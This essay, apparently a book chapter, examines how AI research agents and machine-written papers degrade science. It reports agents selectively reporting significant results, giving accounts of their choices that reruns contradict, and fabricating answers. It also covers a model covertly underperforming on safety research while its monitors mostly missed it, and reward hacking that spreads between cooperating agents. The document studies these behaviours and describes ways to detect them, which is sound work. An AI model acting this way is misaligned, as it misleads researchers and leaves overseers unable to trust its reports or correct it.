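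## How do automated studies go wrong unnoticed?

Automated checks are good at catching errors visible in a paper or its code, such as a wrong sum or a false citation. A paper can pass all these checks and still mislead if its author dropped the analyses that didn't work, swapped the data, or took the idea from someone else. When an agent does these things, the evidence is usually in the record of its work, not in the paper.

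### Searching until something is significant

Someone who runs 20 independent analyses of pure noise at the usual 5% significance level has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of getting at least one significant result. If they report only that result, the paper will have a correct calculation, working code and a p-value below 0.05, and readers won't be able to tell from it that 19 other analyses were run.

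Coding agents can run many analyses in minutes. In *The era of the statisticAIn?*, Kucharski gave Claude Code data on 100 people and asked for interesting patterns. The agent tested every pair of variables and first reported a link between more education and fewer leisure activities (p = 0.019). Even ten unrelated variables form 45 pairs, which gives a 58% chance that at least one pair has a p-value that low. Claude Code did mention that it had tested every pair, so a careful reader could discount the result.

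Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often agents report false findings by simulating 100 trials of an employment programme that had no effect on any outcome. Each trial had 2,000 participants and nine outcomes, such as earnings and self-rated health, measured after six and 12 months. They prompted each agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant effect in 54% of the trials, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 74%, GPT-6.1-Sol in 88% and GPT-6-Luna in 98%.

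All of these effects were false. If the 18 measurements were unrelated, testing each one once and picking the best would give a significant result in about 60% of trials. The two GPT models probably also tried different subgroups and control variables, since the instructions left those choices open.

The prompt asked the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Opus, Sonnet and GPT-6.1-Sol adjusted nearly all their significant p-values for the number of tests they had run, typically more than 300. But no agent gave the adjusted figure as its headline p-value, and it appeared in the opening of only 7% to 25% of the reports on significant findings. Someone who copied only the headline p-value into a paper would therefore miss the warning that the full report often contained.

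Gunsilius and colleagues expose the search by running the agent again. They draw random subsamples of the data and run the agent's reported analysis on each. This sorts the subsamples into a favourable group, where the analysis gives a p-value at least as low as the original, and an unfavourable group, where it doesn't. They then give subsamples from both groups to fresh copies of the agent, with the original prompt, and count how often it picks the same analysis. An agent that ignores the results will pick it equally often in both groups. If *a* is the rate in the favourable group, *b* the rate in the unfavourable group and *p* the reported p-value, then:

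corrected *p* = *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

They tried this on data from a 1994 study by Card and Krueger, who surveyed 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. They asked GPT-6-Luna for the most statistically compelling finding, and it reported that the wage increase had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). In about 3,000 reruns, it chose this analysis 12.6% of the time in the favourable group and 7.2% in the unfavourable group, which raises the p-value to 0.043. Because the number of reruns was limited, the corrected value could be as high as 0.052, so the result no longer clearly passes the 5% test.

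On the simulated trials, the correction cut GPT-6-Luna's false findings from 98% to 5%, but it also misses more real effects. When the programme did raise employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test chosen in advance detected this in 79% of trials, while the corrected test found a significant effect in about half.

An agent's own account of its choices is poor evidence of how it made them. In a test on immigration data, GPT-6-Luna described its extra regressions as a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision to stop or change the model". But in the reruns, it was 2.4 times as likely to pick its reported analysis when the result looked favourable as it was overall. On the minimum-wage data, Claude Sonnet 5.5 declined to lead with the strongest result, on the grounds that the lowest of some 30 p-values would exaggerate the evidence. The reruns showed no sign of selection there. But the same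 model reported false effects in 74% of the simulated trials, so good conduct on one dataset doesn't guarantee it on another.

### Prompts that name the answer

The agents in the simulated trials were free to report any effect. Users can also tell an agent which result they want. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this on SocSci-Repro-Bench by giving agents the original paper and telling them to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and choose the results that "most closely align" with the paper. The table shows how often the agents correctly answered "No Data" to the ten questions that nobody could answer from the files.

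| What the agent received | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 100% | 100% |
| Data, code and the paper | 63% | 90% |
| Data, code, the paper and the instruction to match it | 70% | 60% |

Access to the paper lowered Claude Code's score from 100% to 63%, and with the instruction as well it scored 70%. Alizadeh and colleagues describe this as a fall from 100%, but the instruction itself had no clear effect on Claude Code. Codex did get worse, from 27 correct answers out of 30 to 18. These wrong answers are fabrications, because the agents had no data to search through. The test can't detect specification search on the other 211 questions, because the published number is correct for those and an agent that searched for it would score well.

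Holtdirk and colleagues found that how they framed the prompt made little difference. One version encouraged the agent to support the original claim and another encouraged it to test the claim sceptically, but the share of effect sizes within 0.05 of the published one differed by only four percentage points.

Both results can be right. Holtdirk and colleagues always gave the agent data to analyse and required it to report what its code produced. An agent given an impossible question can only say that it can't answer or make something up. The two teams also measured different things, and an agent can change its conclusion without changing its estimates.

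Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) observed this in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They asked Claude Code and Codex to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, using data that 73 human teams had already analysed. Each agent did the task 20 times with a neutral prompt and 20 times with an instruction to select the results closest to the hypothesis. With that instruction, the share of Claude Code's estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 19% to 26%, which is within the margin of error, but the number of runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from two to 18. For Codex, the number of such runs rose only from three to five.

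Claude Code mostly did this by leaving out the rule for reaching a verdict. With the neutral prompt, half of its conclusions cited a rule it had set in advance, such as requiring four of six estimates to be negative and significant. With the other prompt, only two of the 20 did. A reader who sees only the conclusion would miss the change, but one who also has the plan and the full set of estimates can check whether the agent said beforehand what would count as support.

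Telling the agents that they believed in the hypothesis, without telling them to select results, had little effect on their verdicts. When Gunsilius and colleagues assigned agents political views, Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to produce results that suited its assigned view, but the newer Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna did not. So a model can resist crude attempts to bias it and still produce a false finding when someone asks for a compelling one.

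Readers can also run the analyses that an author left out. In *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science*, a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, Jessica (2026) points out that a coding agent can now easily rebuild a paper's analysis and vary every reasonable choice. If the effect appears in only a few variants, selective reporting is a likely explanation.

### Picking winners by test score

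Machine-learning researchers usually train a method on one part of a dataset, compare versions of it on a second part, the validation set, and keep a third part, the test set, for the final measurement. If they instead pick the version with the highest test score, that score partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 versions are each right 80% of the time and make independent errors. On a test set of 1,000 items, the highest score will be about 82.4% on average.

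Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two open-source research systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2, for this and related faults. They invented a task, sorting sequences of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the models couldn't have learned it in training.

One study tested whether Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist-v2 used leaked test data by giving 20% or 30% of the test items the wrong label. A method that had learned the true rule perfectly would score about 80% or 70%, and a much higher score would suggest that it had seen the test answers. Neither system cheated in this way. But one of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored slightly above the limit because it used only a subset of the data, and another used data that the system had made up. The papers from these two runs didn't disclose this. The AI Scientist-v2 made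 similar substitutions in five runs, and its papers sometimes didn't mention them.

Luo and colleagues then took five candidate results that ranked from best to worst on every measure, and reversed only the test scores. A system following good practice would still pick the same candidate, because the training and validation scores hadn't changed. Both systems instead favoured candidates with high test scores, even when the other scores were weak. The AI Scientist-v2 also preferred easy datasets when it could see the best published score on each one. It then chose from the easiest of five levels 47% of the time, compared with 18% when it couldn't see the scores.

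These faults are very hard to detect from the paper alone. An AI auditor that read only the finished papers classified 51% of cases correctly, which is close to chance. When it also had the code and the logs of the whole process, it got 74% right. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require the code and logs. Both systems are old by now. Developers could fix the selection problem by hiding test scores from the step that picks the results.

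### Borrowed ideas

A language model may reproduce a method from its training data in new words, with no record of the source. In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to presume that 50 AI-written research documents were plagiarized and to look for the sources. Forty were proposals and ten were papers by the original AI Scientist. The experts concluded that 18 of the 50 (36%) copied a published method or borrowed much of it without credit. Researchers who wrote the source papers confirmed 12 of these cases (24% of the documents), including three of the AI Scientist's ten papers.

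One proposal, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", matched a 2023 paper by Lin and colleagues step by step. The paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" appeared in the proposal as a "resonance graph". Expert reviewers in an earlier study had assessed the proposal without noticing the overlap, probably because they were asked to rate its novelty and feasibility rather than to look for a source.

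Software can recognise most disguised copies of a paper when given the original, but it misses more when it has to find the original itself. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. GPT-4o recognised 89% of the copies when they gave it each proposal together with its source. When it had to search a database of papers for the source, as many research systems do to check for novelty, it recognised 68.5%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, caught none of the 36 copies they submitted.

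The study can't show that AI plagiarises more than people do, because the experts didn't examine human-written proposals in the same way. People who expect plagiarism may also overestimate it, and in four cases the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied judged the overlap to be much smaller. The count of confirmed cases takes this into account. Most of the documents came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the rate for current systems could be quite different.

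### Keeping a hypothesis after the evidence turns

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes an April 2026 benchmark by Kevin Jablonka, N. M. Anoop Krishnan and colleagues that examines how agents reach an answer as well as whether it is right. The agents worked on problems such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution, using tools that simulated experiments or ran real equipment. The researchers annotated every step of 619 tasks. The agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and made unsupported claims in 53%. They used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

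An AI agent can change its hypothesis after seeing the results, and readers may not notice if the paper presents only the final hypothesis and the results that fit it. A checker can detect the change by using the agent's log to compare its hypotheses before and after each experiment.

The 68% includes tasks with a single lapse, and Science News gives no figure for human chemists on the same problems. The team also didn't test reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps, so today's leading agents may do better. They still have the fault to some degree, since the agents in the shadow evaluation responded to serious criticism by adding caveats instead of trying another approach.

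### Holding back effort

An agent can also do worse work than it is capable of without saying so. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model had done this on some safety research. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 16% of the graded items when the prompt described the work as capabilities research, which aims to make AI more powerful, and about 10% when the prompt described it as safety research.

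In a paper, this would look like a genuine negative result, and readers might conclude that a promising safety method doesn't work. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour. Comparing matched tasks revealed the gap, but someone who gives an agent a single project can't make that comparison.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitors, and OpenAI says an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so a good result for one model may not hold for its successor. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, but did not find the exact cause.

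### Cheating that spreads

Some research systems use teams of agents, and bad habits can spread between them. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated when they worked alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it. Rejecting the teammate's cheat did little to prevent this, and the agents also cheated on new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

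A test of one agent working alone may therefore be a poor guide to how it will behave in a team. Agreement within a team is also weak evidence that a result is correct, because the agents may all have taken the same shortcut. A developer could check the result by giving the task to a new agent that can't see the team's work. Good habits may spread too. In the society of 936 agents, one agent's warning prompted another to withdraw a flawed paper.

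### Old faults and new ones

Human researchers also search through specifications, report selectively, borrow ideas and cling to failing hypotheses. Their conclusions can also fail to match their estimates. Among the 73 human teams that studied immigration and social policy, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

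Automation mainly makes these faults happen faster. A sample of 20 of those teams ran 16 analyses each on average. Claude Code averaged 53 on the same question, and the agents in the simulated employment trials often counted more than 300. The agents did better than people in one respect. Teams whose members opposed immigration produced estimates that leaned slightly towards the hypothesis, but telling the agents to oppose immigration didn't shift their estimates.

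Automated studies that use the same model are more likely to share mistakes than studies by separate human teams. When teams make different mistakes, some cancel out, and the disagreement warns readers to be careful. Copies of one model can disagree too. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents the same stock-market data and six hypotheses, and the agents differed substantially in what they chose to measure.

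But the copies can also share an unusual default. In the immigration study, Claude Code's main analysis usually included both the number of immigrants living in a country and the number arriving, in order to separate the two effects. None of the 342 analyses by the sampled human teams did this in their main specification. If a default like this is wrong, the error will recur in every study that relies on it, and a replication that uses the same model may repeat it. A reluctance like GPT-6 Astra's could likewise affect every laboratory that uses the model, not just one project as a single researcher's would.

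Agents are easier to investigate than human researchers in one way, because an agent can analyse the data again with no memory of the first attempt. But an exact rerun requires the original prompt and the same version of the model, and companies retire old versions. When Luo and colleagues tested The AI Scientist-v2 in 2025, they had to replace its default coding model with one from OpenAI, because Anthropic had deprecated the default, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that August, the step before retiring it.

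## What happens to the literature when language models write much of it?

A shared fault can spread further when language models write more of the literature. In biomedicine, they now influence the wording of most new papers. But the usual ways of counting these papers don't distinguish well between those where a chatbot fixed the grammar and those where it wrote the manuscript.

### How much of it is machine-written?

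Language models overuse certain words. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 words across 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. After 2022, 796 words became significantly more common, including "underscore" and "emphasize", while 199 plainer ones, such as "good" and "happen", became rarer. "Delve" peaked in 2024 and then fell sharply, probably because developers updated their models and authors learned that the word looked suspicious.

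One such word proves nothing about a single paper, but word counts can show how common model use is in a large collection. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, took the share of papers containing each marker word from 2018 to 2022 and extended the trend to predict what people would have written without models. The trend predicted that 33% of abstracts in December 2025 would contain "these", but 50% did. Call the observed share *q*, the predicted share *p*, and the share of model-assisted abstracts that contain the word *r*. If *β* is the share of abstracts that a model helped to write, then:

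*q* = (1 − *β*)*p* + *βr*, so *β* = (*q* − *p*) / (*r* − *p*)

Nobody knows *r*, but it can't be more than 1. Setting it to 1 gives the lowest possible *β*, which for "these" is 0.17/0.67, or 25%. The true share is higher, because many model-assisted abstracts don't contain "these". Holzwarth and colleagues therefore count papers that contain at least one word from a set. A larger set brings *r* closer to 1 and the minimum closer to the true share. But if the set is too large, nearly every human-written paper also contains one of its words, and the estimate becomes unstable. Among the sets that give stable results, they use the one with the highest minimum.

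Holzwarth and colleagues estimate by this method that a model helped to write or edit 77% of open-access biomedical papers in 2025, and 89% in December. They get 52% for 2024, whereas *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) put that year's figure at just over 12% of papers in all fields. The gap may reflect differences in method as well as field. The earlier method counts only the surplus of papers with marker words, so it misses every assisted paper that would have contained such words anyway.

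The 89% includes any paper in which a model changed even a few sentences. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, the estimate was 68% for discussion sections and 32% for methods sections. The estimates assume that people's own vocabulary has followed its earlier trend. They are too high if authors have picked up words from chatbots, and too low if authors avoid the words best known as signs of chatbot writing.

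Detectors, which classify individual passages, give much lower figures. Richard She's *How Much of the Scientific Literature Is Generated by AI?* (Nanyang Technological University, 2026) used a commercial detector, Pangram, and found at least one AI-written passage in 12.4% of its sample of 2025 biomedical papers. Most of the gap between 12% and 77% is probably papers that people wrote and models polished.

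Detectors don't reliably distinguish light AI editing from AI writing. Karr, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, had a model lightly edit published abstracts, and detectors flagged 38% to 80% of the results. When they ran AI-written versions through a tool that disguises machine text, detectors flagged fewer than 4%. An author who uses a model for light editing is therefore more likely to be accused than one who disguises a machine-written draft.

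*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) applied the detector Pangram to arXiv abstracts in computer science from 2025. Pangram flagged 43.3% of review and position papers and 23.3% of other papers as AI-generated, up from 7.4% and 2.7% in 2023. Mathematicians started writing with language models later. *SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) trained a detector on images of mathematical text, and in August 2026 it flagged 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proof passages in arXiv mathematics papers. A mathematician may still have worked out a flagged proof and had a model write it up.

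Authors could say whether they used AI to write a paper, but they rarely do. Researchers at Peking University found that only 76 of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023 disclosed using AI writing tools, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI use* (2026). About 70% of the journals had clear rules on this.

### More papers, and a cap on them

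arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported when announcing the server's new limit. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Since 1 October 2026, each submitter has been able to post at most two new papers per calendar month. arXiv calls this a stopgap while it improves its moderation. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

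The physicist Contaldi (2026) examined where the growth came from, using only submission counts and author lists. From 2022 to late 2025, papers listed under computer science grew by 24% a year, mostly because more people were studying AI. All other papers grew by 8% a year, about the server's historical rate, so chatbots had no visible effect on their number. Since December 2025, submissions outside computer science have averaged 17% above their earlier trend. The rise began a few months after companies released models that could work on a research task for hours.

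Mathematics grew most, from 3,945 papers in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later. Particle physics is a useful comparison because its theorists and experimenters share conferences and funding. Theory papers grew 4.3% in 2025 and 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers fell from 13.8% to 10.6%. This fits the explanation that agents speed up work people can do entirely at a desk. The counts don't identify which papers used an agent or measure whether the extra papers are any good.

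The cap does little to limit this kind of growth. About two-thirds of the increase in mathematics papers came from a larger number of authors, and the number of single-author papers grew by a factor of 2.7. In September 2026, only 23.5% of mathematics papers had an author who appeared on three or more papers that month, so the cap could have blocked at most that share. Contaldi's own study illustrates how much less time a paper can now take. Claude Opus 5.5 gathered the data, ran the analysis and drafted the text in under four hours, and he estimates that the same work would otherwise have taken him at least a week.

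A limit on the number of submissions also treats careful and careless papers alike. In May, Cole (2026) reported a measure aimed at quality, a one-year arXiv ban for researchers who submit AI slop.

### Who benefits from machine-written prose?

People who don't speak English natively have the most to gain from help with writing, and they use it more. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that models helped with 37% of 2025 biomedical papers from countries where most people speak English natively and 72% of those from other countries.

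Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) followed authors on three preprint servers until June 2024 and dated each author's adoption of language models from the first abstract that a detector flagged. After adoption, authors posted 36% more papers than similar non-adopters on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science server SSRN. The gain ranged from 43% to 89% for researchers with Asian names at Asian institutions, and from 24% to 46% for those with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries.

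Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, argue that the method of dating adoption can produce such a gain even when there is no real one. Suppose a detector flags 10% of abstracts at random. An author who posts one paper in a month has a 10% chance of being flagged, and one who posts five has a 41% chance. The supposed adoption date will therefore tend to fall in a busy month that follows quieter ones, and output will seem to have risen. Renault and colleagues found a similar rise when they assigned flags at random, and again when they used data from before ChatGPT.

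The reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), points out that random flags also pick out prolific authors, many of whom really had adopted the tools, so the placebo test includes part of the real effect. This objection is fair for the random flags but weaker for the data from before ChatGPT, when there was no such effect to include. The size of the gain remains uncertain. Contaldi's flat trend outside computer science doesn't rule out a gain, because if a tenth of authors each wrote 36% more, the total would rise by less than 4%.

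Kusumegi and colleagues also found that complex writing no longer indicates good research. In papers without signs of model use, more complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but in model-assisted papers it went with a lower chance. They found the same reversal in referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a 2024 machine-learning conference. Publication and referees' scores are imperfect measures of quality, but editors who used to judge unfamiliar authors partly by their writing can now rely on it less. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will instead rely more on an author's reputation and institution, which would undo some of newcomers' gains.

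### Studies made from a template

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) examines about 5,000 Americans a year and publishes the results for anyone to download. A researcher can pick one possible cause, such as a vitamin level, and one condition, such as depression, and test whether they are associated. Changing either one gives another paper with nearly the same code and text. With 200 causes and 50 conditions, there are 10,000 possible papers, and about 500 would have a significant result at the usual 5% level even if none of the associations were real.

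*Explosion of formulaic research articles* (Suchak et al., 2025) found 341 papers that used the NHANES health survey to tie a condition to a single factor. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, but 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. These conditions usually have many causes, so a study of one factor can easily mistake a side effect of poverty or age for a cause. Some papers also used only certain years of the survey without saying why, which can be a sign of specification search. When Suchak and colleagues corrected 28 of the associations with depression for the number of tests, only 13 remained significant.

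The evidence that AI is responsible here is mainly the timing. Paper mills, businesses that sell authorship of ready-made papers, used templates before ChatGPT, and a person can run these regressions without AI. Analysing public data is also a legitimate and cheap way to do research, and 13 of the 28 associations did survive. But an agent makes each further paper almost free, as Novy-Marx and Velikov showed by generating hundreds of finance papers. They reported how many signals they had tested, whereas the NHANES tests are spread over many teams, so no single author has the full count and a reader of one paper can't correct for it.

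### References that don't exist

A language model without a search tool writes a reference the way it writes any other text, by choosing words that are likely to come next. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine an invented article on single-session therapy. The three listed authors have published together, and the title uses words from their real papers. The volume number fits the year, and the digital identifier begins like others from the same journal. Because every part resembles something real, the fake reference is hard to spot by eye.

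Naddaf and Quill's team at Nature worked with a company, Grounded AI, to screen about 4,000 publications from 2025. They checked the 100 most suspicious by hand and confirmed that 65 cited at least one publication that didn't seem to exist. If the same share of the roughly 7 million scholarly publications that year did so (65 of 4,000, or about 1.6%), the total would be more than 110,000. The true number could be higher, since the team checked only 100 by hand and sampled only large publishers, which can afford to screen references.

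Maxim Topaz and colleagues at Columbia University found lower rates using a stricter definition, which excludes references that are just badly formatted. According to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), they found fabricated references in one of every 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Nature's rate for 2025, about one in 62, is about seven times theirs, but the rate they measured still rose tenfold in about three years.

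Grounded AI's tool flags about ten times as many suspect references in journal submissions as in published work. Alison Johnston, who co-edits a political economy journal, rejected a quarter of roughly 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references.

Searching a database and citing only what turns up, known as retrieval, prevents most invented citations. Asai and colleagues (2024) found in *OpenScholar* that GPT-4o without search invented 78% to 90% of its citations on their questions, while their retrieval system cited about as accurately as human experts. In a test of Google's ScientistTwo without its final repairs, about 1% of references failed the check.

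Retrieval doesn't help if a model garbles the reference afterwards. A dental journal article cited a nonexistent Nature paper attributed to the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac, who had written a preprint with a similar title. A co-author said the team had verified ChatGPT's suggestions, but a corrupted one was introduced during drafting. Looking up every reference again just before publication would catch this kind of error, but not a citation of a real paper that doesn't support the claim. Even Skepthical missed about half of the planted citation errors.

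### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

Machine learning works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who adopt it may move towards the same well-documented questions. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for this narrowing in 41.3 million papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. But AI use was associated with a 4.63% smaller range of topics and 22% less engagement between scientists.

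Productive scientists may be more likely to adopt new tools, so the threefold difference may not be due to AI alone. The study also covers several decades of machine learning, mostly before ChatGPT, so it provides little evidence about papers that a language model helped to write.

Bekkerman and colleagues examined the more recent period by measuring how much the technical terms in randomly chosen papers differ. In mathematics and physics, diversity stayed level through 2025. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began years before ChatGPT, as researchers converged on deep learning. Most of an apparent sharp fall in the health and life sciences after 2022 disappeared when the team removed 105 stock terms from passages such as licence notices and author contributions, which journals had been standardising.

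These results are compatible with those of Hao and colleagues, who compared papers that used AI with papers that didn't. A modest narrowing among some papers might not show in the average for a whole field. The data also end before the surge of 2026. The evidence on reading habits suggests broadening rather than narrowing. Kusumegi and colleagues found that adopters of language models cited slightly newer and less famous work, and were 12% more likely to cite books.

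*AI Coding Agents Rival Human Methodological Diversity in Social Science*, by Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, compared how human teams and coding agents analysed the same data on immigration and social policy. Codex's methods were about as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code's were nearly three times as diverse. Methods could still narrow as language models write more of the literature, even if topics don't, but there was no sign of it in this comparison.

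That conclusion depends on what counts as diversity, because running many variants of one approach can't replace the disagreement between people who define the question differently. Claude Code ran more analyses than the human teams, but its results were more alike. Weighting each team equally, 22% of the human estimates were significantly negative and 19% significantly positive, compared with 19% and 4% for Claude Code. On a combined measure of support for social policy, both agents' estimates fell within a narrower range than the human ones, apparently because the agents built the measure from a more uniform set of questions.

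### Bad papers in systematic reviews

Doctors and policymakers often rely on systematic reviews, which collect every study on a question and may combine the results into one average. Larger studies count for more in that average. Suppose ten honest trials of equal size find no effect on average, and someone adds two fabricated trials of the same size that report an effect of 0.5 standard deviations. The combined average rises to 0.08. If each fabricated trial is listed with four times as many patients as an honest one, the average rises to 0.22, which could be enough for doctors to recommend a treatment that does nothing.

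*Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* (Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) warns that fabricated papers written with AI could distort reviews. Reviewers already cite retracted papers unknowingly, and most of these reviews remain uncorrected a year after their authors are notified, according to the University of Cambridge, where four of the paper's authors work. Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar and found more than 130 fabricated papers produced with GPT models, as HKUST Library notes. Such papers therefore exist where reviewers search, but reviewers also screen what they find, and it isn't known how often a machine-written fake has changed a review's conclusion.

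Reynolds and colleagues propose a network of databases that AI systems would update continuously under human supervision. When a study proved unreliable, the system would remove it and recalculate every result that depended on it. This would fix the long delay in correcting those results after a retraction, but only once someone had identified the bad study. The NHANES papers would be harder to handle, because their data are real and their arithmetic may be correct. A reviewer would have to exclude them because their design was weak or because other teams had run tests and not published them.

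### Models trained on model-written papers

Papers published now will also be used to train future language models. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. The models got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

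When language models learn from papers written by earlier models, rare information disappears first. Suppose one paper in 1,000 mentions an unusual side effect, and each new model learns only from 1,000 papers that the previous one wrote. There is a 37% chance that none of the 1,000 mentions it, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it. Small errors in how each model represents the data also accumulate, because the next model is trained on its output as if it were correct.

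In that experiment, each generation's text replaced the text before it. The scientific literature doesn't work like this, since old papers stay available when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two cases. For linear regression, a simple method of fitting a line to data, they proved that replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. After ten generations, it is ten times the first model's error. If each generation's output is instead added to everything before it, the error after *n* generations is at most the first model's error multiplied by:

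1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

This sum never exceeds about 1.64, however many generations follow. In experiments with small language models and image generators, performance likewise declined when synthetic data replaced real data but held up when synthetic data was added to the real data. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original text.

Later work qualified this reassurance. When data accumulate, the training set keeps growing, and training on all of it takes more and more compute. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan et al., 2024) limited each model to a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data and found that performance declined at first but then levelled off. *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob et al., 2024) proved for a simplified model that even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the results.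 So a model may avoid collapse and still be worse than one trained on the same amount of human text. Developers can reduce the harm by filtering synthetic text, if they have a reliable way to tell good text from bad.

None of these results shows whether models will give more false answers. The language-model experiments measure how well a model predicts text, and a model that has learned a popular mistake is better at predicting papers that repeat it. Keeping the old literature in the training data also keeps its errors. For example, the black plastic paper's mistaken reference dose of 42,000 ng will stay there alongside the correction, and any machine-written summary that repeats it adds another copy. To find out whether such errors spread, researchers would have to test successive models on independently checked claims and trace the false answers back to the papers they came from.

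## Who knows what a machine-written paper claims?

A reader who finds the black plastic paper's mistaken reference dose in a summary will probably believe it. Most scientific knowledge spreads through this kind of trust. Few people who cite a chemical measurement have seen the raw data, and many couldn't interpret them. The philosopher Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that such beliefs can still be rational, because the reader has good reason to think that the author has good reason for the claim.

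A reader who accepts a claim on the author's word has reasons to trust the author, who may, for example, have the right training and have done the experiment. Those reasons aren't evidence for the claim, and it is no better supported after a thousand people have accepted it this way. So the chain of trust has to end with somebody who has the evidence.

When the exposure estimate in the black plastic study turned out to be wrong, Liu and colleagues could explain that they had misread a formula from a 2018 study. Suppose they had instead worked like the scientist imagined in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026), who assigns a project to an agent and hears two weeks later that it has analysed the data and drafted a paper. The scientist likes the draft, revises it and has the agent submit it to a journal.

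If a reader then asks why the estimate uses that formula, the scientist doesn't know. The agent can offer an explanation, but it may not be the real one. The scientist can also go through the code and the log, but would then be following the analysis for the first time after publishing it. The files may contain sound evidence, but until someone examines it, the reader is relying on a scientist who doesn't know what it is. The laboratories that ran the society of 936 agents may already be in this position.

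### True, trustworthy and understood

A literature is true if its claims are mostly correct. It is trustworthy if readers have good grounds for believing those claims, and it is understood if somebody can explain why they hold and when they would fail. People usually want all three, but a literature can have some without the others.

AlphaFold2, a program from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape of a protein from its chemical sequence. In a 2020 contest, the organisers gave entrants the sequences of proteins whose measured shapes weren't yet public, and AlphaFold2 came close to the measurements for most of them. Biologists therefore have good reason to use its predictions, though nobody can state the principles it uses to reach them. *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that the predictions are still scientific knowledge, because knowledge can belong to science as a whole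 even if no individual can follow it.

A literature could also be mostly true without being trustworthy, if nobody had measured how often it was wrong.

### Can a program vouch for a claim?

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that it can't. They start from the philosopher Robert Brandom's account of what people do when they assert something:

1. To assert a claim is to take responsibility for it. The speaker undertakes to defend it with reasons, and others can hold the speaker to that.
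2. A machine can't be responsible for anything it does.
3. A machine therefore can't assert anything, and its output isn't testimony.
4. So the output gives nobody a reason to believe a claim unless a person vouches for it.

Brandom's example is a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. The squawk is a good sign that something red is nearby, but the parrot can't defend the statement or work out that the thing isn't green.

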